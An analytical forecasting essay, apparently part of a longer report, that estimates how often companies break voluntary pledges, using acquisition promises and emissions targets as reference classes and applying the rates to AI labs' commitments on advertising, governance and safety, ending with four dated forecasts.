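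Laplace's rule has a related problem when a forecaster applies it to the history of a single promise, because the result depends on the chosen unit of time. LinkedIn's promise has lasted just over ten years. Treating that decade as one successful trial gives a 33% chance that the promise will fail in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show this problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* and instead put the chance of no failure in the next t years at 1/(1+t/T), where T is the number of years without a failure so far. For LinkedIn, this gives a 50% chance of failure in the next decade, whatever the unit of time.

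*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises the more serious objection that the rule's starting risk can be unrealistically high. With yearly trials, the rule gives a new promise a 50% chance of failing in its first year, although none of the 11 acquisition pledges failed that soon. The article recommends basing the starting risk on similar past cases.

That correction helps with new promises, but under a rule of this kind the estimated risk of failure still falls with every year a promise survives. But the acquisition pledges became more likely to fail as they aged. LinkedIn's ten good years suggest that Microsoft has had reason to leave it alone, but they are weak evidence of what a new chief executive would do.

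### Vague promises and disputed verdicts

Deciding whether a company broke a promise of independence takes some judgment. When the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018) counted the promises in a coalition agreement, it avoided part of this problem by including only verifiable ones.

Applying the same rule to the acquisitions leaves roughly five companies. The promises at DoubleClick, Nest and WhatsApp were about data, the one at Oculus was about logins, and Supercell's buyers promised that it would stay in Finland. Four of these five promises failed, which gives an estimate of 71%, close to the 69% for all 11. Vague wording therefore doesn't seem to explain the high failure rate, though five cases are too few to rule it out.

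A lenient researcher could reasonably count three more promises as kept, which would cut the number broken from eight to five out of 11. Google and Facebook reversed their breaches at YouTube and Oculus, and Instagram users can still keep their photos off Facebook. A strict researcher could instead raise the number from eight to ten, counting LinkedIn's promise as broken because one executive came to oversee both LinkedIn and Office, and Red Hat's because its back-office staff moved to IBM.

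The five-year figure depends more on which dates are used. With the earlier possible dates for Oculus (2016) and Nest (2018), four of the 11 promises failed within five years, which raises the estimate from 23% to 38%. A lenient researcher would still count two failures within five years, because the three promises most open to a lenient reading all lasted longer than that.

### Several promises by the same buyer

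The promises made when Facebook bought Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus were not independent of each other. Slashdot's *Facebook's Plan To Let Companies It Buys Live Independently is Over*, which quotes a 2018 TechCrunch article, describes a single policy of letting acquired companies run themselves with Facebook's resources. If Mark Zuckerberg lost faith in that policy, all three promises were likely to fail at about the same time, so counting them as three separate failures overstates the evidence.

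Google also made three of the promises and Microsoft two, so the 11 companies had only six buyers. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo each broke at least one promise, while IBM and Tencent broke none. Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp had different owners but faced similar competition, so their licence changes are not fully independent either.

The next table shows how these choices affect the estimate for voluntary acquisition pledges, using their outcomes so far.

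| Method | Broken | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdicts | 8 of 11 | 69% | 43–90% |
| Lenient verdicts | 5 of 11 | 46% | 21–72% |
| Strict verdicts | 10 of 11 | 85% | 62–98% |
| Only promises that are easy to check | 4 of 5 | 71% | 36–96% |
| Facebook's three companies counted once | 6 of 9 | 64% | 35–88% |
| Facebook's companies left out | 5 of 8 | 60% | 30–86% |
| One verdict for each buyer | 4 of 6 | 63% | 29–90% |

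More than half of the other buyers' promises also failed, so Facebook's record alone does not explain the result. The researcher's verdicts matter more, because they can change the estimate by almost 40 percentage points. Having two researchers judge the promises independently could at least show how often they disagree.

### What a complete group of pledges shows

None of these checks corrects for selection bias, because they all use the same list of companies. We can see how large the bias can be only in a field where researchers know the outcomes of both famous and obscure promises. Corporate emissions targets, which Jiang and colleagues studied, come close.

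The study used company reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. It included targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years, and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. A target counted as failed if the firm reported in 2021 that it had missed it. A target counted as "disappeared" if the firm still reported to CDP but had stopped mentioning the target before meeting it.

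Between 8.5% and 39% of the 1,041 firms failed, depending on how many of the 320 silent firms are counted as failures. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes two of the silent firms. Finnair had promised to cut its emissions intensity by 17%, but was only about halfway there in 2019 and did not report the outcome in 2020. Hyundai Motor moved its target to 2030 and 2050 to match government goals and the Paris Agreement.

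The true rate probably lies between the two extremes. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* reports that the researchers could work out the result for 117 of the silent firms, and that 63% of those would have missed their targets. If the rest were similar, about 202 of the 320 silent firms failed. Adding the 88 known failures gives 290 of the 1,041 firms, or 28%.

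Even 28% may be too low. The study counted a firm as successful if it met one target and went silent about another, and it left out firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. The firms also reported their own progress. But a firm that had replaced its 2020 target with a tougher one may not have cared about missing the old one.

Research on newer climate targets has similar results, but it measures progress before the deadline, so some firms that are behind may still catch up. The review *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?* describes two studies that compared firms' progress with a steady path to their goals. Firms were behind on 35% of the targets in one study and 42% in the other.

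### How news coverage can hide failures

A researcher who had learned about the 2020 targets only from the press would have seen 48 successes, three failures and none of the silent firms. Laplace's rule would then give a failure rate of 8%, with an interval of 2% to 16%. The estimate from the full group is 28%, which is more than three times as high and outside that interval.

The press mostly repeated what firms chose to announce. Twelve firms, all of which had succeeded, issued press releases about their results, and all 12 received coverage. Of the 78 failed firms whose sustainability reports Jiang and colleagues could find, only 26 admitted the failure. The three failures that reached the news, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, were all among those 26, so firms that admitted failure were more likely to get bad press than firms that kept quiet.

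Firms also had little reason to report a missed target. On average, announcing a target improved a firm's environmental ratings and the tone of its press coverage, while missing one brought no measurable penalty. The share prices of FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by 4% to 6% relative to the market around the time of the news, but two firms are too few to show that the coverage caused the falls.

The measured failure rate also depends on how researchers search the news. In the 2023 version of their study, Jiang and colleagues found 14 articles about successful targets. For the published version, they used a longer list of search terms and found 48 successful firms. They found the same three failures both times, so the failure rate would be 18% or more based on the first search and 6% based on the second.

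News reports can also be wrong. Trellis, a trade publication, reversed the study's main result and reported that 88 firms had met their targets and 633 had failed.

In politics, the bias is in the opposite direction. Müller found that newspapers mention broken promises more often than kept ones. Treating the broken share of those mentions as the failure rate would imply that politicians break 67% to 71% of their promises.

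### Adjusting the acquisition pledges

Nobody knows how much more likely a broken acquisition pledge is than a kept one to appear on a list like the one used here, but we can calculate the failure rate under different assumptions. If broken pledges are twice as likely to appear, each kept pledge on the list should count as two. The three kept pledges then become six, and the failure rate falls from 73% (8 of 11) to 57% (8 of 14).

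The table uses raw proportions, without Laplace's adjustment. Its first row applies the reporting bias from the emissions study, where reporters covered 3.4% of the known failures and 7.6% of the successes.

| Chance that a broken promise appears on the list, compared with a kept one | Broken so far | Broken within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 times as high | 86% | 21% |
| The same | 73% | 18% |
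| Twice as high | 57% | 14% |
| Five times as high | 35% | 9% |

The list probably overrepresents broken promises, because most of its cases come from journalists and campaigners looking back at acquisitions that had gone wrong. Promises about data may be an exception, since outsiders seldom notice when these are broken.

Allowing for biased selection changes the five-year figure less than the long-run figure, because six of the eight broken promises had lasted more than five years. For a voluntary promise by a large technology company, a reasonable starting estimate seems to be a 10% to 25% chance of failure within five years and 40% to 75% within ten. Strict verdicts would raise both ranges. The ranges are judgements, not statistical intervals, and they apply to promises made at acquisitions of about $1 billion or more.

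## What do these rates predict for AI labs, and how do the labs' own records compare?

The failure rates for voluntary acquisition pledges are a useful starting point for estimating how often AI labs will break their promises about advertising, independence after a sale, and their legal form.

The labs' own record is not an independent test of these rates. OpenAI's changes to its structure are one reason people began asking how long such pledges last, so any list of lab pledges is likely to include the ones that went badly.

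### Advertising in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI doesn't seem to have promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT, its chatbot. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort". Less than two years later, in January 2026, he confirmed that ads were coming, citing the cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay, Storyboard18 reports. A company may still use a last resort, so Altman's remark, like Netflix's denial in 2019, doesn't count as a pledge.

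OpenAI made more definite promises when it announced the ads. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying it keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data. OpenAI also said advertising would never drive ChatGPT's answers. Users can't easily tell whether an advertiser's money has affected an answer, so these promises resemble Google's promise about DoubleClick's data more than WhatsApp's promise about ads.

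OpenAI announced in March, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, that it would expand its trial of ads in ChatGPT beyond the United States, and in May it named Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust. In a poll described in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 users of AI answer services said they would keep using free versions that carried ads. If OpenAI has lost few users, other labs have less reason to fear running ads too.

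Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude, its AI assistant, "will remain ad-free", with no sponsored links beside users' conversations. This is a proper pledge because anyone who uses Claude can check it. Anthropic made it about five years after its founding, so it is a late promise, like those that Redis and Elastic made about their licences. It also helped Anthropic distinguish itself from OpenAI, and a promise like this is easy to keep as long as it attracts customers.

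Forrester calls Anthropic's ad-free status "likely temporary". That is an opinion with no date attached, and the promise has survived its first ten months.

### DeepMind under Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Neither company published a detailed promise of independence. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never named the board's members. DeepMind kept its own chief executive and offices, and for years it described itself as autonomous. It sought a legal structure that would have made it more independent of Google, but the talks ended without agreement in 2021.

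In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. If the original understanding counts as a pledge, it lasted 9 years and 3 months, about as long as Google's promise about DoubleClick. The merger came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Google suddenly needed its researchers to work on products. Microsoft absorbed GitHub for much the same reason. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined group, so a lenient researcher could argue that DeepMind gained as much control over Google's research as it lost over its own.

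DeepMind's 2016 promise about patient data is easier to judge. The company said it would never link the data it handled for British hospitals to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 it announced that the team behind its hospital app would move to Google. DeepMind told critics that the hospitals still controlled the data. On a strict reading, though, the move broke the promise after a little over two years, because the app was about to become a Google product.

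### Legal form at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would not need to earn a financial return. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. It capped their returns, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap.

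The founding description therefore held for 3 years and 3 months, and the cap for 6 years and 7 months. The nonprofit has kept control for almost 11 years. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it holds 26% of the company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director.

That agreement makes the promise of nonprofit control more like a British post-offer undertaking, because OpenAI gave it to a public authority. The agreement also lets a safety committee within the nonprofit halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit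 on the company's board, and Aprill said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its power over the chief executive once, when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The episode still suggests that a legal right to control a lab can have little force when the lab's staff and investors oppose the people who hold that right.

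xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in March 2023. It dropped that status by May 2024, about 14 months later, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI is not known to have promised to remain a benefit corporation, so this is closer to a company leaving the B Corp movement than to a broken pledge. It shows how quietly a company can give up the status.

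### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic announced in September 2023 that an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would eventually elect a majority of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The arrangement remained in place after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, gives the trust a special share for electing most of the directors. It gives another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, to a company owned by the seven co-founders.

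The founders' share offsets Delaware's 2020 rule change, which made it easier for shareholders to drop a public benefit. The public can hold at most 49.9% of the general vote at Anthropic (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so outside investors cannot outvote the founders. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

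The trust is weaker than "elects a majority of the board" suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant in early October, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know how the trust could be dissolved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their influence comes mainly through the directors they choose.

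KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes two further safeguards. Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes replacing the board slower. If the trust's share passed to someone else, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. For now the promise counts as kept, although nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trust overrule management on anything important.

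### The labs' record beside other companies'

| Lab | Commitment | Began | First clear departure | Time elapsed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Google | Autonomy after the sale | January 2014 | Merged with Google Brain, April 2023 | 9 years 3 months | Broken |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit with no need for financial returns | December 2015 | For-profit arm, March 2019 | 3 years 3 months | Broken, though the nonprofit keeps control |
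| OpenAI | Cap on investors' returns | March 2019 | Cap removed, October 2025 | 6 years 7 months | Broken |
| xAI | Benefit corporation status | March 2023 | Dropped by May 2024 | About 14 months | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic | Trust to elect most of the board | September 2023 | None clear | Over 3 years so far | Kept |
| Anthropic | No advertising in Claude | February 2026 | None | 10 months so far | Kept |

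Four of the six commitments failed, but that share means little because they differ so much in age. Counting only commitments at least five years old would also mislead, because it would exclude both of Anthropic's.

Dividing failures by years of observation gives a fairer comparison. The labs had four failures in about 24 years, or 16% a year. The 11 voluntary acquisition pledges had eight failures in about 73 years, or 11% a year. With only four failures, the labs' true rate could be from about 4% to 42% a year, so the difference may well be due to chance.

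The labs' failure rate also depends on whether OpenAI's founding commitment counts as kept. If it does, because the nonprofit still controls the company, the labs have three failures in about 32 years, or 9% a year, which is slightly better than the other technology companies. The labs' record gives no good reason to think that their promises last much longer or shorter than anyone else's.

### Reasons to expect a worse record

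AI labs need far more money than most of the companies in the earlier cases did. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so at that pace it would need about 12 years to take in $800 billion. Revenue is growing fast, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, but commitments on this scale would be hard to meet if sales disappointed. OpenAI gave its infrastructure costs as a reason for introducing ads.

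Competition can make a lab regret a promise that its rivals never made. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom". Two months later Anthropic adopted a 14-day delay before it uses new models for some research, although Amodei was recommending a law with a delay of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times interpreted the gap as a sign of investor pressure (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

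Labs also change quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Acquisition pledges tended to fail after events such as a change of leader or strategy. If a lab goes through such events three times as often as an older technology company, a promise may be as likely to fail within five years at the lab as within 15 years at the older company. Nobody has measured this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that the low failure rate in the first five years applies to labs.

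### Reasons to expect a better record

Amodei thinks competition can also push labs towards keeping promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a lab that breaks its word may lose people it can't easily replace.

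This account comes from the head of a company that benefits from it. Staff also don't always use their power to defend a pledge. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used theirs against the board that was supposed to protect the mission. Employees who hold shares may lose money if a pledge slows the company down.

The public watches labs more closely than it watched most of the acquired companies. Two state attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, and Anthropic now has to publish accounts and disclose its risks to shareholders. In September 2026 Anthropic also committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and by November it had begun working with some. Anthropic kept that promise, though the promise is recent and demands much less of the company than slowing down would.

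Unusual ownership should also help labs keep their promises, but perhaps less than it seems. Anthropic's founders can resist investors who want to drop a promise, and Lichtenberg reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their financial motive to break promises. But founders who control a company can still break its promises themselves. Mark Zuckerberg had voting control of Facebook when it broke its promises about Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus.

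### Which past cases Claude's promise belongs with

Anthropic's promise about ads belongs to several reference classes: voluntary promises by large technology companies, promises made before any sale, promises about advertising, and promises by AI labs. Each class gives a different estimate of the chance that the promise fails within five years, a difficulty forecasters call the reference class problem.

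| Reference class | Broken within 5 years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of no advertising (WhatsApp, Ello and Signal) | 0 of 3 | 20% (1–60%) |
| Voluntary acquisition pledges | 2 of 11 | 23% (5–48%) |
| Founding pledges | 1 of 4 | 33% (5–72%) |
| AI labs' commitments | Calculated from a yearly risk of 9% to 16% | 38% to 58% |

The promises about advertising are the closest in subject to Anthropic's, but the three companies that made them were not much like Anthropic. Signal is a nonprofit, Ello was tiny, and WhatsApp's owner did not need it to make money right away. The other AI labs are the most like Anthropic in their finances and competitors, but most of their commitments were about legal structure, and those commitments are on the list partly because they were broken.

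It seems better to base the estimate on what would make the promise fail than to average the classes. Averaging gives about 31%, but it treats the classes as equally good evidence, even though the labs' rate depends on a disputed verdict and a biased sample. Anthropic would presumably introduce ads because it needed money from people who use Claude without paying, so its finances and its rivals' behaviour matter more than its legal form. On that view, the estimate should start near the rates in the first three rows and move up a little for the pressure on labs.

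Details about Anthropic that these classes all ignore should count if they would have helped to separate kept promises from broken ones in the past. For example, the estimated chance of a broken promise might start at 23%, or odds of about 0.3 to 1. If a feature of the company is twice as common among kept promises as among broken ones, the odds halve to 0.15 to 1 and the estimate falls to 13%. A feature equally common among both, such as a sincere statement by the chief executive, shouldn't change the estimate.

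Anthropic's high revenue may help it keep its pledges, since the three acquired companies whose promises lasted all had revenue above $2 billion. But that pattern came from the same few cases, and those companies didn't have Anthropic's spending commitments. The founders' votes matter more. Of the factors Cao measured among B Corps, a change of owner had the largest effect on departures, and nobody can take control of Anthropic by buying its shares on the stock market. Together, revenue and the founders' votes might cut the odds of a broken pledge by a quarter or a third, which would roughly cancel the increase from the pressure on labs.

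### Why safety pledges have the weakest match

No set of promises outside AI closely resembles a lab's promise to hold back a dangerous model. A promise not to run advertising costs a company some revenue every year, so each year it keeps the promise is a small test. A lab that promises to stop training under certain conditions gives up nothing until those conditions arrive, and then it may lose its lead, so five years without them would be little evidence of what the lab would do.

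The company often decides for itself whether the conditions have been met. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Outsiders cannot check that promise because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. A study of election pledges would have excluded it for that reason.

More specific safety promises have had mixed results. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, after 2 years and 5 months, Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped the requirement to pause regardless of what other labs did. Google's AI principles of June 2018 ruled out work on weapons, and Google removed that passage in February 2025, after 6 years and 8 months. Both commitments are well known because the companies dropped them, so they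 may not be typical.

The most comparable complete sets of pledges are corporate emissions targets and the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Both consist mainly of promises to do something, so they are little help in judging whether a company will keep a promise not to do something profitable.

A lab can also have a good reason to change a safety rule, such as replacing an old test with a better one. Counting every revision as a breach would penalize labs for improving their rules, but almost no revision would count as a breach if we accepted every explanation. A single rate of broken pledges isn't enough either, because some broken pledges can do much more harm than others. Facebook reversed its login rule for Oculus after two years with little lasting harm, but a lab can't recall a dangerous model once other people have copied it.

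### Four dated forecasts

These forecasts start from December 5, 2026. The ranges are judgements about how far a reasonable person could move the estimate, not statistical intervals.

| Pledge | Main reference class | Horizon | Chance of failure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising in Claude | Promises of no advertising and voluntary acquisition pledges | February 2031 | 25% | 10–45% |
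| Anthropic's trust can elect most of the board | Voluntary acquisition pledges and labs' legal commitments | December 2031 | 20% | 7–40% |
| 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | Labs' safety commitments, a weak match | November 30, 2027 | 20% | 8–45% |
| Character.AI's buyer will not receive under-18s' data | Enforceable acquisition promises | December 31, 2027 | 5% | 1–15% |

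The promise about Claude fails if Anthropic shows, or announces that it will show, paid placements beside or inside conversations on any plan, even if subscribers could avoid them by paying more. The chance of failure by February 2028 is much lower, at perhaps 7%, because no advertising promise in the earlier cases failed that soon.

The forecast about the trust concerns its legal right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Neither a vacant seat nor a board that never disagrees with management would count as failure. The estimated chance of failure is well below the labs' overall rate because Anthropic has just described the trust to new shareholders, and Stokel-Walker notes that any change would need the agreement of several groups. The estimate would be lower, but the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust.

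On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic adopts the wait "as an experiment" and gives no end date. The promise is broken if Anthropic ends or shortens the wait, or if good evidence shows that it made an exception. A longer wait, or a law that requires one, would count as keeping the promise.

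The risk of an exception here depends more on the number of new models than on the number of months. If three models qualify in the first year and each has a 5% chance of leading Anthropic to make an exception, the chance of at least one exception is about 14%. The rest of the estimate allows for Anthropic openly ending the experiment. The pressure to end it is strong, since Mowshowitz takes the share filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI. A breach might also stay secret unless the outside evaluators check for one and publish their findings.

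The wait is short, which makes it easier to keep but limits its value. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that observing it throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for a law would delay it by about two months. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop without waiting for its competitors, a criticism that would apply even if the labs kept most of their promises.

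Character.AI, a bankrupt company whose users chat with invented characters, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would pass to the buyer "under the terms of the transaction". A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around December 31.

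The 5% estimate is far below the 40% for enforceable acquisition promises because the 40% came from only three cases and this promise is unusually well protected. The seller has to exclude the data only once, while it still controls them, and a court is overseeing the sale. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general have also moved to block the sale, and that they count 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American accounts. The forecast assumes that the sale goes through, and it fails only if a public record shows that the buyer received accounts Character.AI had identified as belonging to minors.

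That definition leaves out the more likely problem of children who gave a false age, whose conversations will pass to the buyer with the adults' accounts. The buyer is also acquiring Character.AI's models, and Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should first find out what data went into them. The assurance names only Smirks and Pangs, so it doesn't clearly cover the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, which would be entitled to buy the platform if the first deal collapsed.
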